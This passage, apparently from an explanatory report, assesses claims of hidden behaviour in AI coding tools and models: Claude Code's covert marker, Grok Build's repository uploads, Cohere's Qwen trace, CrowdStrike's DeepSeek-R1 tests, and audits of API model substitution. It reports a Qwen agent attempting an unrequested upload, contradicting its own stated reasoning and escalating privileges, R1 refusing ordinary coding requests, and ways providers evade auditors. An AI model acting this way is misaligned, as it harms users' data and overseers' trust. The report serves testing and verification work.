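These reproductions establish only how the program writes the date, which is less than some headlines claimed. Schmalbach points out that he captured no live traffic. Thereallo had no custom address set, so on that computer the function would have written the ordinary date. When a user sets a custom address, the request goes first to whoever runs the server at that address. A reseller might forward the marked sentence to Anthropic unchanged or rewrite it. A tester could find out what a particular gateway does by setting one up, sending a marked request through it and recording what it passes on to Anthropic. That test could show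 that the marker arrived, but not that anyone at Anthropic read it.

The best evidence that Anthropic meant to read the marker comes from the company. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, wrote on X that the function was "an experiment we launched in March" to stop abuse by unauthorised resellers and to protect against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. He said the team had since built stronger protections, had been meaning to remove the marker for a while, and would do so in the next day's release. Agentpedia doubted that anyone at Anthropic had called it a March experiment, but The Decoder and CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* both quote Shihipar's words. March is slightly earlier than the release of 2 April, but he may have been counting from the start of the work.

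Version 2.1.197 followed on 1 July. Agentpedia notes that the release's public list of changes doesn't mention the marker either, so confirming the removal, like finding the marker, requires reading the software itself. According to the security company Penligent (2026), Anthropic has not published a technical account of how its servers processed the marker or how long they kept the data.

### What China's warning claimed

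On 8 July, China's National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry runs, warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code. According to Reuters, the warning described a "built-in monitoring mechanism" that could send sensitive information, including users' location and identity-related identifiers, to remote servers without their consent. CBS News reported that the data goes to Anthropic's own servers. The database told users to uninstall versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 or upgrade.

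The range of versions in the warning is correct, but the developers had already published it, and news reports of the warning describe no further test. The warning therefore adds little to the evidence from the code.

The function read a time-zone setting, so "geographic location" overstates what it recorded. Users can change that setting, and hundreds of millions of people share the same one. Schmalbach found that the function didn't look up an internet address, search for a VPN or examine the computer's network connections. A German developer in Shanghai for a week might get the slash, while a Chinese developer whose computer is set to London time wouldn't. The host name is also weak evidence of location, since someone in Berlin can use a Chinese router.

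The words "identity-related identifiers" fit even less well. Three bits can sort users into at most eight groups, too few to identify anyone. The code that Thereallo published shows that the program puts the user's email address, if it has one, in the same block of text as the date, but that line is in plain English and isn't part of the marker. If the phrase refers to the email address, the database describes a different function from the one developers had exposed, and its description should have made that clear.

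*Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that people in China weren't supposed to be using Claude Code. This is a reasonable point about Anthropic's terms, but it doesn't address the complaint. The marker also affected people elsewhere who used a router on the list, and a maker can hide a function from unauthorised users too.

The four claims deserve different grades:

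- **Behaviour:** strong for the claim that the program wrote the marker under the stated conditions. Others can read the same code, several people did, and Anthropic's engineer confirmed it. The evidence that marked requests reached Anthropic is medium, because the code and the engineer's statement both suggest it but nobody has published a recording. For the claim that the marker transmitted users' identities, the evidence is low, and the code contradicts it.
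- **Concealment:** strong. The release notes didn't mention the function, but the better evidence is the disguise. Anthropic scrambled the lists and put the result in punctuation that looks normal. It may have done so only to keep resellers from noticing, but this also hid the marker from everyone else.
- **Purpose:** strong for intent, since nobody writes 147 scrambled domains and four kinds of apostrophe by accident. For the stated aim of stopping resellers and distillation, the evidence is medium. The lists fit that aim well, but they don't rule out others, and the explanation comes from the company.
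- **Consequence:** medium for the claim that Anthropic could use the marker to recognise requests from listed routers, since this depends on the requests arriving. For the database's "severe threat" to users, it is low. No one has shown that the marker led to the loss of a file or a password.

### Was the marker a backdoor?

There is a serious case for calling the function a backdoor. It was deliberate and undisclosed, had a trigger, and passed on details of the user's computer without permission. LegitMichel777 argued that a program with full access to a user's files and command line should never do this, because the same secrecy could hide remote control or data theft.

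Like Fable 5's hidden restriction, the marker is a good reason to be more suspicious of Anthropic's products. But the marker itself can't open a file or run a command. Claude Code could already do both before Anthropic added the marker, and users had knowingly given it that power.

The people who examined the code made more cautious claims than those in the Chinese database. Thereallo wrote that "This is not a malicious feature", but considered it a strange choice for a tool that depends on users' trust. Thereallo also wrote that any serious opponent could get around it by changing the host name or the time zone. It would therefore mostly catch ordinary developers with unusual set-ups. Schmalbach rejected the label "proven spyware" and called it "covert route fingerprinting". McCann (2026) reports in *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute* that Anthropic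 describes it as an anti-abuse experiment and not a backdoor.

Under this report's definition, a backdoor must give someone access or control. The marker only gave Anthropic a small amount of information, inside a request the user was already sending, so "undisclosed telemetry through a covert channel" is a more accurate term. The marker would be a backdoor if Anthropic's servers had used it to secretly give some customers worse answers, because that would be control. No one has published evidence of this, and inspecting the code on the user's computer couldn't provide any.

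### Whole projects from Grok Build

Two weeks after the Claude Code story, the researcher cereblab found a far larger flow of data in a rival product, Grok Build. For *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (2026), cereblab installed version 0.2.93 on a Mac, recorded its hash and captured its traffic with a proxy. Grok Build didn't use certificate pinning to block the proxy.

The test projects were Git repositories, which store a project's files along with a history of saved changes. A repository can therefore still contain a password that someone deleted years ago. cereblab put a unique marker in each test file and used fake passwords, so that any text in the captured traffic could be traced to its source without exposing real secrets.

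Grok Build sent data from the computer by two routes. The first carried requests to the model, which any hosted assistant has to send. When Grok Build read a file of passwords, it sent the passwords unredacted by this route. The second carried uploads to a storage area called "grok-code-session-traces", a name that also appears in the program's readable text.

To test whether the uploads depended on what the model read, the researcher made a repository of 12 GB of random files and recorded a session in which the model didn't read them. Random data barely compresses, so the size of the upload roughly equals the amount of repository data sent. Requests to the model totaled 192 KB. Over the same period, Grok Build uploaded 5.10 GiB to storage, mostly in pieces of about 75 MB, and the server accepted every piece. The researcher stopped recording before the upload finished, so this test doesn't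 show that Grok Build would have uploaded all 12 GB.

cereblab put the ratio between the two amounts at about 27,800 to one, and many news reports repeated it. In Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) it is about 26,000, apparently calculated from rounded figures. Either number is a poor measure of how badly the product behaved, because it depends on the size of the test repository. With the same 192 KB of model traffic, a 10 MB project could give a ratio of only about 50. The comparison is useful for a different reason. More than 5 GiB of random data can't fit into 192 KB, so Grok Build must have uploaded files that it never sent to the model.

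The canary test is better evidence because it identifies a particular file. The researcher, cereblab, planted a file with a unique marker in one of their real projects and told Grok Build to reply "OK" without reading or opening any files. Grok Build still uploaded a Git bundle, a single file that can hold a whole repository. The researcher rebuilt the project from the captured copy, recovering four saved changes and 47 files, including the canary file, word for word. A second, unrelated project with a different marker gave the same result.

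### The opt-out that didn't stop the upload

Many users who worried about privacy would have turned off "Improve the model". The canary test ran with that option off, and the upload happened anyway. xAI's server still sent the program the setting "trace_upload_enabled: true". The Hacker News (2026) explains that the option controls whether xAI may train on the data, not whether the code leaves the machine.

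Other settings did work. A developer called wetlink, who had a copy of Grok Build with the same hash, wrote in a comment on the report that a line in the program's configuration file blocked the upload of whole repositories. Wetlink also said at first that the program ignored two other privacy settings, but settings already on wetlink's computer had overridden them, and both worked in a clean test. Comparing results with a condition on and off is reliable only to the extent that the tester controls everything else that could affect them.

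An early draft of the original research contained a similar error. It concluded that the large uploads failed and that Grok Build deleted the data locally. cereblab had measured the traffic of only one process (a running part of a program) and seen less than 1 MB, but a separate process handled the uploads, and some went directly to Google's servers. The full recording showed the missed traffic, and cereblab withdrew the claim. In the final report, cereblab lists what the research didn't prove, including that xAI trained on the code, and acknowledges that the logs of three smaller tests no longer exist.

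Wetlink's own logs recorded 339 queued uploads from four repositories. In one session, the "repository" was the user's entire home folder. A queued upload may not have completed, so these logs are weaker evidence than the captured bundle, but they come from a second machine and a different person. Hindustan Times' *Why Elon Musk's xAI is facing backlash* reports that a software security expert named Hari took the program apart and also found that it uploaded a complete project without the model using any tools.

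The researcher also compared rival products. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex sent no bundle of the repository, according to The Hacker News. Google's Gemini tool sent none while idle, but a usage limit cut its realistic test short, so that comparison is incomplete. The result for Claude Code and Codex weakens one innocent explanation, that every coding assistant needs to upload the whole project to work.

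### What xAI said and changed

On 13 July, the uploads stopped because xAI had turned the function off remotely. The program on the researcher's computer was still version 0.2.93, but no uploads occurred in six new tests, and the server was now sending "disable_codebase_upload: true". Another developer, Peter Dedene, saw the same setting on his account.

The company, now part of SpaceX and also called SpaceXAI, replied on X that it never keeps code from business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. It said everyone else could use the "/privacy" command to turn off retention and delete earlier data. cereblab tested the command and found that it changed what xAI keeps but not what the program sends. Musk promised that the company would delete all data users had uploaded up to then.

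Two days later, xAI published Grok Build's source code. Willison quotes the announcement: "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." This could be true of the configuration setting wetlink tested, but it would mislead anyone who thought turning off "Improve the model" had disabled the upload. Gergely adds in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* that xAI said it had switched off retention by default for all users from 12 July.

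Publishing the source code makes Grok Build much easier to read, but it doesn't prove that the program customers download comes from that code. To prove that, someone would have to build the program from the published files and show that it matches the download. The release also looked hurried, since an engineer who tried to run its automated tests got more than 190 errors, according to Gergely.

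The evidence that Grok Build uploaded whole repositories is strong. The captured bundle, the stated version and hash, the canary file and the work of other developers would together be enough, and Musk's promise to delete uploaded data also implies that such data existed.

The evidence for concealment is medium. cereblab found no mention of the upload in the installation and quick-start material but didn't search all of xAI's documents. The privacy policy covers the use of customers' data in broad terms, and wetlink found switches for uploading session traces in a guide that came with the program. But The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* reports that xAI had marketed the tool as not transmitting code. A dated copy of that marketing would raise the grade to strong.

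The evidence that somebody built the uploader on purpose is also strong. The program contains a component named "xai-data-collector" and readable text about "collecting workspace files", and it changes its upload method as projects grow. But the evidence for any particular motive is weak. Musk said that keeping some data helps with debugging. Gergely objects that this doesn't explain uploading the Git history, which might be useful for training, but he still thinks the likely cause was a few engineers who wanted easier debugging. Willison had seen no official explanation for the uploads.

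xAI could read the uploaded files. The evidence for this is strong, because the researcher rebuilt a whole project from the same data that the server had accepted. It is unknown whether anyone at xAI did read customers' code or whether a leaked password caused harm, and the evidence for either is weak. Users should still change any password that was in an uploaded repository, as an easy precaution.

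Grok Build's upload is much closer to a backdoor than Claude Code's marker is, because it gave xAI access to files that the user had told the assistant not to open. It is still unclear whether xAI had disclosed the upload. The upload meets the definition of a backdoor unless xAI's documents from before 12 July clearly described it, in which case it was a badly designed feature with a bad default.

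### Beyond the user's computer

Neither inspection can track what happens to data after it reaches a server. A traffic recording can show that xAI's storage accepted a file, but not who opened it, whether it became training data or when xAI deleted it. Axios noted that customers had no obvious way to check the deletion themselves. They would need an auditor with access to xAI's storage, backups and access logs.

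Even on the user's own machine, a program's behavior can change while its hash stays the same. The same Grok Build 0.2.93 file uploaded repositories on 12 July but not on 13 July. A later version, 0.2.99, still contained the upload code, according to The Hacker News, so xAI could turn uploads back on without an update. A tester therefore has to save the version, the date and the settings the server sent.

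A recording with nothing suspicious in it doesn't rule out hidden behavior. For almost three months, anyone who tested Claude Code with Anthropic's own address would have captured an ordinary date. Someone using a listed router would have captured the marker but might well have missed it, because it looked like punctuation. A program could also suppress suspicious behavior when it detects a proxy. Reading the code reduces these risks, but only for code that is on the user's machine.

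The installed program usually does not contain the model's weights. If the weights cause Quill to write insecure password code for Portuguese projects, an inspector will find nothing in the program that checks the language of the comments. The recorded network traffic will show only the project going out and insecure code coming back.

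## Controlled tests of what a model does

If the cause of Quill's bad password code is in the weights, an outsider can study it through the product only by using the product many times. A tester gives the model some projects with Portuguese comments and others with English comments, and counts how often it writes insecure code for each group. This kind of black-box test works on both hosted and downloaded models.

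### How to design the test

Before the first run, the tester has to write down the suspected condition and the outcome that will count as a hit. In Quill's case, the condition is Portuguese comments, and a hit could be any program that stores passwords in readable form. Someone who reads 500 programs and then defines "insecure" can find a difference in almost any direction.

She then takes a set of programming tasks and makes two versions of each, identical except that one has comments in English and the other in Portuguese. A Spanish version is worth adding, because if Spanish comments also produce bad code, the condition is probably "any language other than English", which is much less suspicious than one specific to Portuguese.

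She keeps everything else the same, including the model version, the system prompt, the tools and the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. She can't control which version a hosted product runs, but she can alternate between Portuguese and English projects so that an update in the middle of the test affects both groups equally. If she ran all the English projects on Monday and the Portuguese ones on Tuesday, she couldn't tell the effect of the language from the effect of an update on Monday night.

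The number of runs decides whether a difference means anything. Suppose 30 per cent of 500 Portuguese projects get insecure code, against 20 per cent of 500 English ones. The standard error of that gap, which is the typical size of its random variation, is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 500 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 500) = 2.7 percentage points

Chance alone produces a gap of more than two standard errors only about one time in twenty, and this gap is nearly four. With 50 projects in each group the standard error would be 8.6 points, and the same gap of ten points would be weak evidence. (The formula treats all runs as independent. Five runs of the same task tend to have similar results, so they are worth less than one run each of five different tasks.)

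Rival models provide another comparison, as in the proposed test of Keeper's code. If two rivals produce insecure code for 28 per cent of the Portuguese projects and 19 per cent of the English ones, Quill's behaviour is real but ordinary. If they show no gap, the cause is specific to Quill, though it may not be intended.

### Cohere's test of a Qwen model

Quill's tester knows which condition she suspects. Often, though, testers see the odd behaviour first and have to work out what caused it. That happened to Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses and governments, when it tested Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes what Cohere reported on 26 October.

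The prompt came from a Microsoft benchmark that tests AI agents on the work of a security analyst, and it asked for a rule to catch malicious downloads. The model first looked through a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs it could use, and read the machine's settings for looking up internet addresses. It then tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage area in Beijing and checked whether the upload had worked. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox (a closed-off environment for running untrusted software) had no outside connection.

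Just before this, the model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. Headlines emphasized the contradiction. Both CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* and IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* use the word "secretly", which implies concealment. But the model's command was in plain text, visible to anyone who read the record of the run. The reasoning a model writes before acting is also just output, and it doesn't reliably predict the action that follows.

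Cohere then reran the same prompt from a clean start, and this time the model wrote a correct detection rule. Across all its tests, Cohere puts the rate of the behaviour at fewer than one call in 100,000. According to Reuters, Cohere calculated that a service whose agents take 10 million actions a week could still see up to 100 attempts a week.

### The arithmetic of rare events

If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

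1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model shows a behaviour once in 100,000 runs, a thousand runs have about a 1 per cent chance of showing it. So an outsider who tries Qwen a thousand times and sees no upload has learned almost nothing about Cohere's claim.

The same formula gives the number of clean runs needed to exclude a rate. If the true rate were p, the chance of n clean runs in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives about 3 / p, which statisticians call the rule of three. A tester who wants to exclude any rate above one in 100,000 with 95 per cent confidence needs about 300,000 runs without a hit.

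| Runs | Chance of at least one hit if the rate is 1 in 100,000 | Highest rate still possible after no hits, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 1 in 34 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 334 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 1 in 334,000 |

A rate based on one or two events is also very uncertain. Suppose Cohere saw a single upload attempt in 200,000 calls. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about one in 8 million to one in 36,000, which means between about one and 280 attempts a week for the service with 10 million weekly actions. The rate also depends on Cohere's mix of tests. The behaviour might never occur in a service whose agents mostly answer questions about invoices, and might occur more often in one whose agents move files all day.

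Cohere's single clean rerun shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the prompt sets off the upload no more than 95 times in 100. This counts against a trigger in the prompt that works every time, but a trigger that works one time in ten would usually produce a clean rerun too. About 300 clean runs of that prompt would exclude any rate above 1 per cent at the same confidence, and would take far less work than a general test of 300,000 runs.

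Finding out what makes a rare behaviour more common is harder still. Suppose a tester suspects that security tasks double the rate, from one in 100,000 runs to two. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, she would need about 2.4 million runs with security tasks and as many without. Few outsiders can afford that many runs, so testers look for ways to make the behaviour more frequent.

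### When the tester writes the start of the command

Cohere took this shortcut. It gave the model the beginning of its own network command, let it write the rest, and did this hundreds of times. Researchers call this eliciting a behaviour. This method produced much higher percentages than one in 100,000, and readers can easily confuse the two kinds of result.

In 23 to 36 per cent of these completions, the model wrote the address 169.254.169.254. Constantin explains that servers on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds fetch temporary access keys from this address. Cohere interprets the completions as attempts to grab credentials. They could be, but the address also appears in many public set-up scripts and security tutorials, so a model trained on them would often write it after the start of a network command. The address also has no particular connection with Alibaba, whose own cloud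 uses a different one for the same purpose. Fetching a key from this address also does not send it to anyone.

Cohere then added the option that saves a download to disk. The share of completions with a web address rose from 4 to 92 per cent, and the share with a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 to 23 per cent. The watchlist host that appeared most often was an Alibaba file proxy.

Most of the 46-fold rise, from 0.5 to 23 per cent, occurred because a command that saves a download needs an address to download from. If all four figures are shares of all completions, completions included an address 23 times as often after the change, but the share of those addresses that were on the watchlist only doubled, from about 13 per cent (0.5 / 4) to 25 per cent (23 / 92). The 13 per cent rests on very few cases, since 0.5 per cent of a few hundred completions is one or two.

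The relation between the elicited and the unprompted behaviour is a simple product:

P(upload) = P(model starts the command) × P(model names that server, given the start)

Cohere's completions measure only the last factor, how often the model names a watchlist host once it has begun a transfer command. Suppose it does so in 23 per cent of cases, and begins a transfer command that nobody asked for once in 25,000 calls. It would then contact a watchlist host unprompted about once in 109,000 calls. If it began such a command once in 10 million calls, the 23 per cent figure would still be correct, but the risk would be 400 times smaller.

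The Indian Express reports that critics made the same complaint, arguing that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour when it should have measured how often Qwen does this on its own. The criticism is right about the completions, but it doesn't apply to the original attempt, which Cohere says happened without any such help. IBTimes UK aptly compares the model in the completion runs to an advanced autocomplete, but the original run had no half-written command to complete.

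The completions would be more useful if they were compared with those of other models. Anyone could give the same partial commands to an American model, an older Qwen model and one of Cohere's own. If the American model often names Amazon's storage servers and Qwen names Alibaba's, both are probably repeating addresses from the infrastructure their makers use. If only Qwen writes addresses that its maker controls, even when the surrounding text mentions another cloud provider, innocent repetition becomes a less likely explanation.

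### Training residue or a call home

Cohere offers two explanations, which The Vanguard USA (2026) summarises as either harmless remnants of training environments or a deliberate mechanism for calling home. It also reports Cohere's view that nobody outside the lab that trained the model can say which is right.

The harmless explanation is training residue, meaning behavior left over from training. To teach a model to act as an agent, developers place it in thousands of simulated working environments and reward it when it completes a task. If many of Alibaba's practice environments stored their files on Alibaba's cloud, the model would have earned rewards for saving files there, and might occasionally do so in a task that doesn't call for it. Reuters mentions a related possibility, that Alibaba failed to remove details of these environments from the training data.

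Several details fit this explanation better than espionage. The model sent a test string rather than a file someone might want to steal, then checked whether the upload had worked, as a program does when it tests a new storage connection. Cohere found another odd habit in a separate offline test. The model tried to create a RAM disk (a fast temporary drive in the computer's memory) without administrator rights, and when the container blocked this, it used a Linux feature to make itself administrator within a space of its own. That would help a model finish an exercise quickly, but it would not send data to China.

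None of this rules out a deliberate mechanism. Malware often sends a harmless test message to check a connection, so the test string is only moderately more likely if the cause is innocent residue. If the string had a probability of 0.9 under residue and 0.3 under a planted mechanism (both invented figures), observing it would triple the odds of residue relative to a planted mechanism. A mechanism that fires less than once in 100,000 calls, whatever the machine contains, would also be an odd thing to plant because it would miss nearly all valuable data. However, a mechanism with a rare, unknown trigger would look the same from outside.

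After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published the raw traces of its security tests on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with a script for reproducing the behaviour. The Indian Express reports that one researcher who analysed the traces concluded that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor to transfer users' data. The word "invent" matters here. A model can make up a plausible name for a storage area that doesn't exist, in which case the upload would fail even with an open connection. (Invented names carry a risk of their own. Somebody else could register a name that the model often makes up and collect whatever arrives.)

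Cohere has an interest in the outcome because it may win government business if officials grow warier of Chinese models. It markets itself as a "sovereign AI" provider whose customers keep control of their data, and it competes with free open-weight models like Qwen. In the same post, published a few days after the American order against DeepSeek became public, it called on governments to clarify whether their restrictions on Chinese AI also cover models running on government computers. But Cohere also reported the low rate and the clean rerun, both of which weaken its case, and admitted that it couldn't determine intent. Its co-founder Ivan Zhang said that Cohere had seen strange behaviour in its own models' traces, including attempts to break out of their sandboxes.

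Alibaba could do much to settle the question by searching its training environments for the address in the trace. Reuters could not reach the company outside business hours on the day of the report, and The Vanguard USA found no response in Cohere's post or in TechCrunch's coverage. Alibaba's silence that day is not evidence of anything, because an innocent company may need more than an evening to check.

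### Grades for the Cohere case

The evidence that the model made the attempt is medium. The trace is public, outsiders have read it, and Cohere named the model and the benchmark. But a competitor recorded it, and a trace is a text file that its owner could edit. The evidence would become strong if someone with no stake recorded another unprompted attempt, although at this rate that could take hundreds of thousands of calls.

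Cohere's Nick Frosst claimed more broadly that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". The evidence that this applies to the whole family is low, because it rests on very rare behavior in one preview model. The evidence for the high percentages in the completion runs is medium and could improve quickly, since anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights and run the script.

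The evidence for concealment is weak. Nothing suggests that Alibaba knew about the behavior, and it couldn't have hidden the behavior without knowing about it. The evidence for purpose is also weak, as Cohere more or less concedes.

On the claim about consequences, there is medium evidence that a machine with an open connection would have sent the request, because the model wrote a working command and only the sandbox stopped it. The evidence that Alibaba would receive a customer's confidential data this way is low, because no one has shown the model sending anything but a test string, or that the storage area would have accepted it.

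This is enough evidence for a company to take a simple precaution. It can limit an agent to an approved list of addresses, which stops the upload whether it comes from residue or a backdoor. Zhang's advice that companies treat open models like any program downloaded from the internet is sensible for American and Canadian models too.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

Unlike Cohere, which looked for the cause of one strange run, the American security company CrowdStrike started with a suspected cause and tested it. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, published in November 2025, reports CrowdStrike's test of whether the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when a prompt mentions a subject the Chinese government considers sensitive.

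The prompts combined an ordinary programming task with a few words about who the program was for. One asked for code to handle PayPal payment notifications for a financial institution based in Tibet. Others mentioned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. None of these details should affect how a program stores a password. CrowdStrike sent 30,250 prompts to the model and gave the same tasks to Western models for comparison. It ran the downloaded weights on its own machines, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the results.

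Without any such additions, 19 per cent of R1's programs had severe vulnerabilities. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 per cent did. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50 per cent. The relative increase was 43 per cent, and the absolute increase was 8.2 percentage points, or about one more flawed program for every twelve requests. A reader who sees only "50 per cent" might think that half the programs were flawed.

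A more serious problem with this comparison is that the prompt adds two things at once, Tibet and industrial control systems (the software that runs factories and power stations). Such software may simply be harder to write securely. In September 2025, the Washington Post reported figures from CrowdStrike's research, in which 22.8 per cent of answers for industrial control systems were flawed without a political addition. If this figure comes from the same model and the same scoring, industrial control accounts for 3.8 of the 8.2 points and Tibet for the other 4.4.

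The 4.4-point gap may be due to chance. Both percentages are consistent with groups of 250 answers, since 57 out of 250 is 22.8 per cent and 68 out of 250 is 27.2. If the groups were that size, the standard error of the gap is about 3.9 points, so a gap of 4.4 could easily arise by chance. A tester would need roughly 1,500 answers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of this size. CrowdStrike also tried many combinations of words. Someone who compares a hundred harmless phrases with a baseline should expect about five statistically significant differences from chance alone, and the largest will look impressive if it is reported without the other 99 comparisons.

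The refusals are harder to explain away. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while the Western models almost always wrote it. In its reasoning, R1 often produced a detailed plan for the program and then refused anyway. CrowdStrike was running the bare model, so the refusals must come from the weights. But users can see a refusal, so it is a restriction and not sabotage. The refusals also make the figures on flawed code harder to interpret. According to the Post, 42.1 per cent of R1's answers were unsafe when the control system was for the militant group Islamic State, but R1 refused 61 per cent of requests for that group. The remaining answers may not be typical of what R1 would have written if it had not refused so often.

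CrowdStrike added a larger example, an app to help a Uyghur community stay in touch. R1 wrote the app without any real check on who was using it, so anyone could have opened the administrator's page and read members' data. CrowdStrike asked for the app repeatedly, and in 35 per cent of the versions, R1 protected passwords badly or not at all. It then asked for a similar website for a football fan club, and those versions had less severe flaws. This comparison is closer to a good test than the Tibet figures, although the two requests differ in more than the mention of Uyghurs.

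### What CrowdStrike concluded about intent

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code, and suggested that the flaws were a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In CrowdStrike's view, training the model to comply could have taught it to associate words like "Falun Gong" with something bad, and this association then affected its code.

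Side effects of this kind have experimental support. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. CrowdStrike suggests the reverse, that training a model's attitudes could affect its code. The experiment shows that narrow training can have surprisingly wide effects, but not that this happened to R1.

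The Post also raised an even simpler explanation, that the difference came from the training data. If that data contained better code from American projects than from Tibetan ones, the model could have learned to write worse programs for Tibet without any political training. A good replication would therefore include places that appear in code as rarely as Tibet but are not politically sensitive in China, such as Greenland or Paraguay. If naming Greenland has the same effect as naming Tibet, the model is probably reacting to an unusual prompt. Researchers should also keep the task fixed, add only the place name, and publish all the answers, including refusals.

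The evidence that political words made R1's code less secure is medium. CrowdStrike stated its method, ran a comparison and used weights that anyone can download, but its best-known comparison changed two things at once, and it published examples rather than the full set of answers. CrowdStrike also sells protection against insecure software, so a repeat by a team without that interest would strengthen the evidence a lot. The evidence for the refusals is also medium, though the effect is so large that a few dozen runs would confirm or refute it. The evidence for concealment and purpose is low. The evidence that anyone has used these flaws to break into the systems of a Tibetan bank or a Uyghur group is also low, because the test programs had no users.

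### A changed answer and a changed ability

Even a large and repeatable difference can be misread, as a dispute over ChatGPT showed in July 2023. Many users believed that OpenAI was secretly making GPT-4 worse, much as users later suspected Anthropic of doing with its models. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and seemed to confirm their suspicion. The model's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, and the share of its programs that ran without edits from 52 to 10 per cent.

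*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) argued in reply that the tests had measured changes in behaviour, not a loss of ability. All 500 numbers in the prime test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100 per cent and one that always answered "not prime" would score zero, though neither could recognise a prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried numbers that weren't prime, they found that the March version had mostly been guessing "prime" and the June version "not prime". On a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, always giving either answer would score 50 per cent.

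The code test had a different flaw. By June, GPT-4 had begun to put its programs between marks that tell a chat window to display them as code. The scoring system tried to run the whole answer, marks included, and counted it as a failure without checking whether the program inside the marks was correct.

The original researchers revised their paper. With 500 primes and 500 other numbers, they still found that accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent. They attributed part of the fall to the June version responding less to the instruction to think step by step. They also reran the code test with the marks removed, and the June programs then did better than those from March. The model had changed, and this was a real problem for anyone whose software depended on the old format. But "OpenAI has made GPT-4 unable to recognise primes" was a claim about ability, and adding "on purpose" would have made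 a separate claim about intent, for which the test contained no evidence.

Testers of backdoor claims can make two mistakes. If every prompt contains the suspected condition, the test can't show what the model does without it. And a scorer that searches answers for certain words or addresses measures the answer's form as well as the model's behaviour. Reading about thirty of the failed answers by hand usually reveals the second mistake.

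### Does the API still serve the same model?

OpenAI gave the two versions of GPT-4 different names, so the researchers knew which one they were testing. Often nobody outside the company knows which version is running. Programs usually reach a hosted model through an API, an interface that accepts a request and returns an answer, and the provider could replace the model behind it with a cheaper or altered one. An undisclosed replacement would itself be a hidden behaviour, and it would spoil any test long enough to span the change.

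Asking the model for its name is no help, since a model can easily get its own name wrong. A better method is a two-sample test, which asks whether two collections of answers could have come from the same source. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the API and to a reference copy of the model, and measures how similar the answers are within each collection and between the two. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

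MMD² = average similarity within collection A + average similarity within collection B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If the average similarity is 0.6 in all three cases, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0, and the test detects no difference. If answers from different collections average only 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2. To check whether 0.2 could be chance, the tester pools the answers to each prompt, divides them at random into two new collections and recalculates the result, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 50 of the random divisions give 0.2 or more, she can reject the idea that the original collections came from the same model, with at most a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

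Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed this approach in *Model Equality Testing*. With an average of ten answers per prompt, their test detected a range of alterations with a median power of 77.4 per cent, so it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, one or two of 31 services running the released weights would fail by chance, so most of the eleven differences must be real.

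A test that finds a real difference between the two sources does not prove deception. Providers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run and slightly changes its answers. They may also use a different temperature or have a bug in their software. Whether the provider hid the difference depends on what it told its customers. A customer who paid for the full model has a reasonable complaint even if the change was harmless.

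Later work has made the tests cheaper and found ways to evade them. Many APIs can return each word with the probability the model assigned to it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly request a single word and average these probabilities. They report that this can detect a change as small as one step of further training, at as little as a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The method doesn't work if the provider withholds the probabilities or reports false ones.

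Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that tests based on text alone have trouble detecting a dishonest provider that substitutes a compressed copy of the same model, or that uses a substitute for only some requests. A provider might also recognise the auditors' prompts and send those to the genuine model. Auditors can guard against this by using prompts that resemble ordinary customers' requests. If the provider cooperates, it can also run the model on special hardware that produces a signed statement of which software it has loaded.

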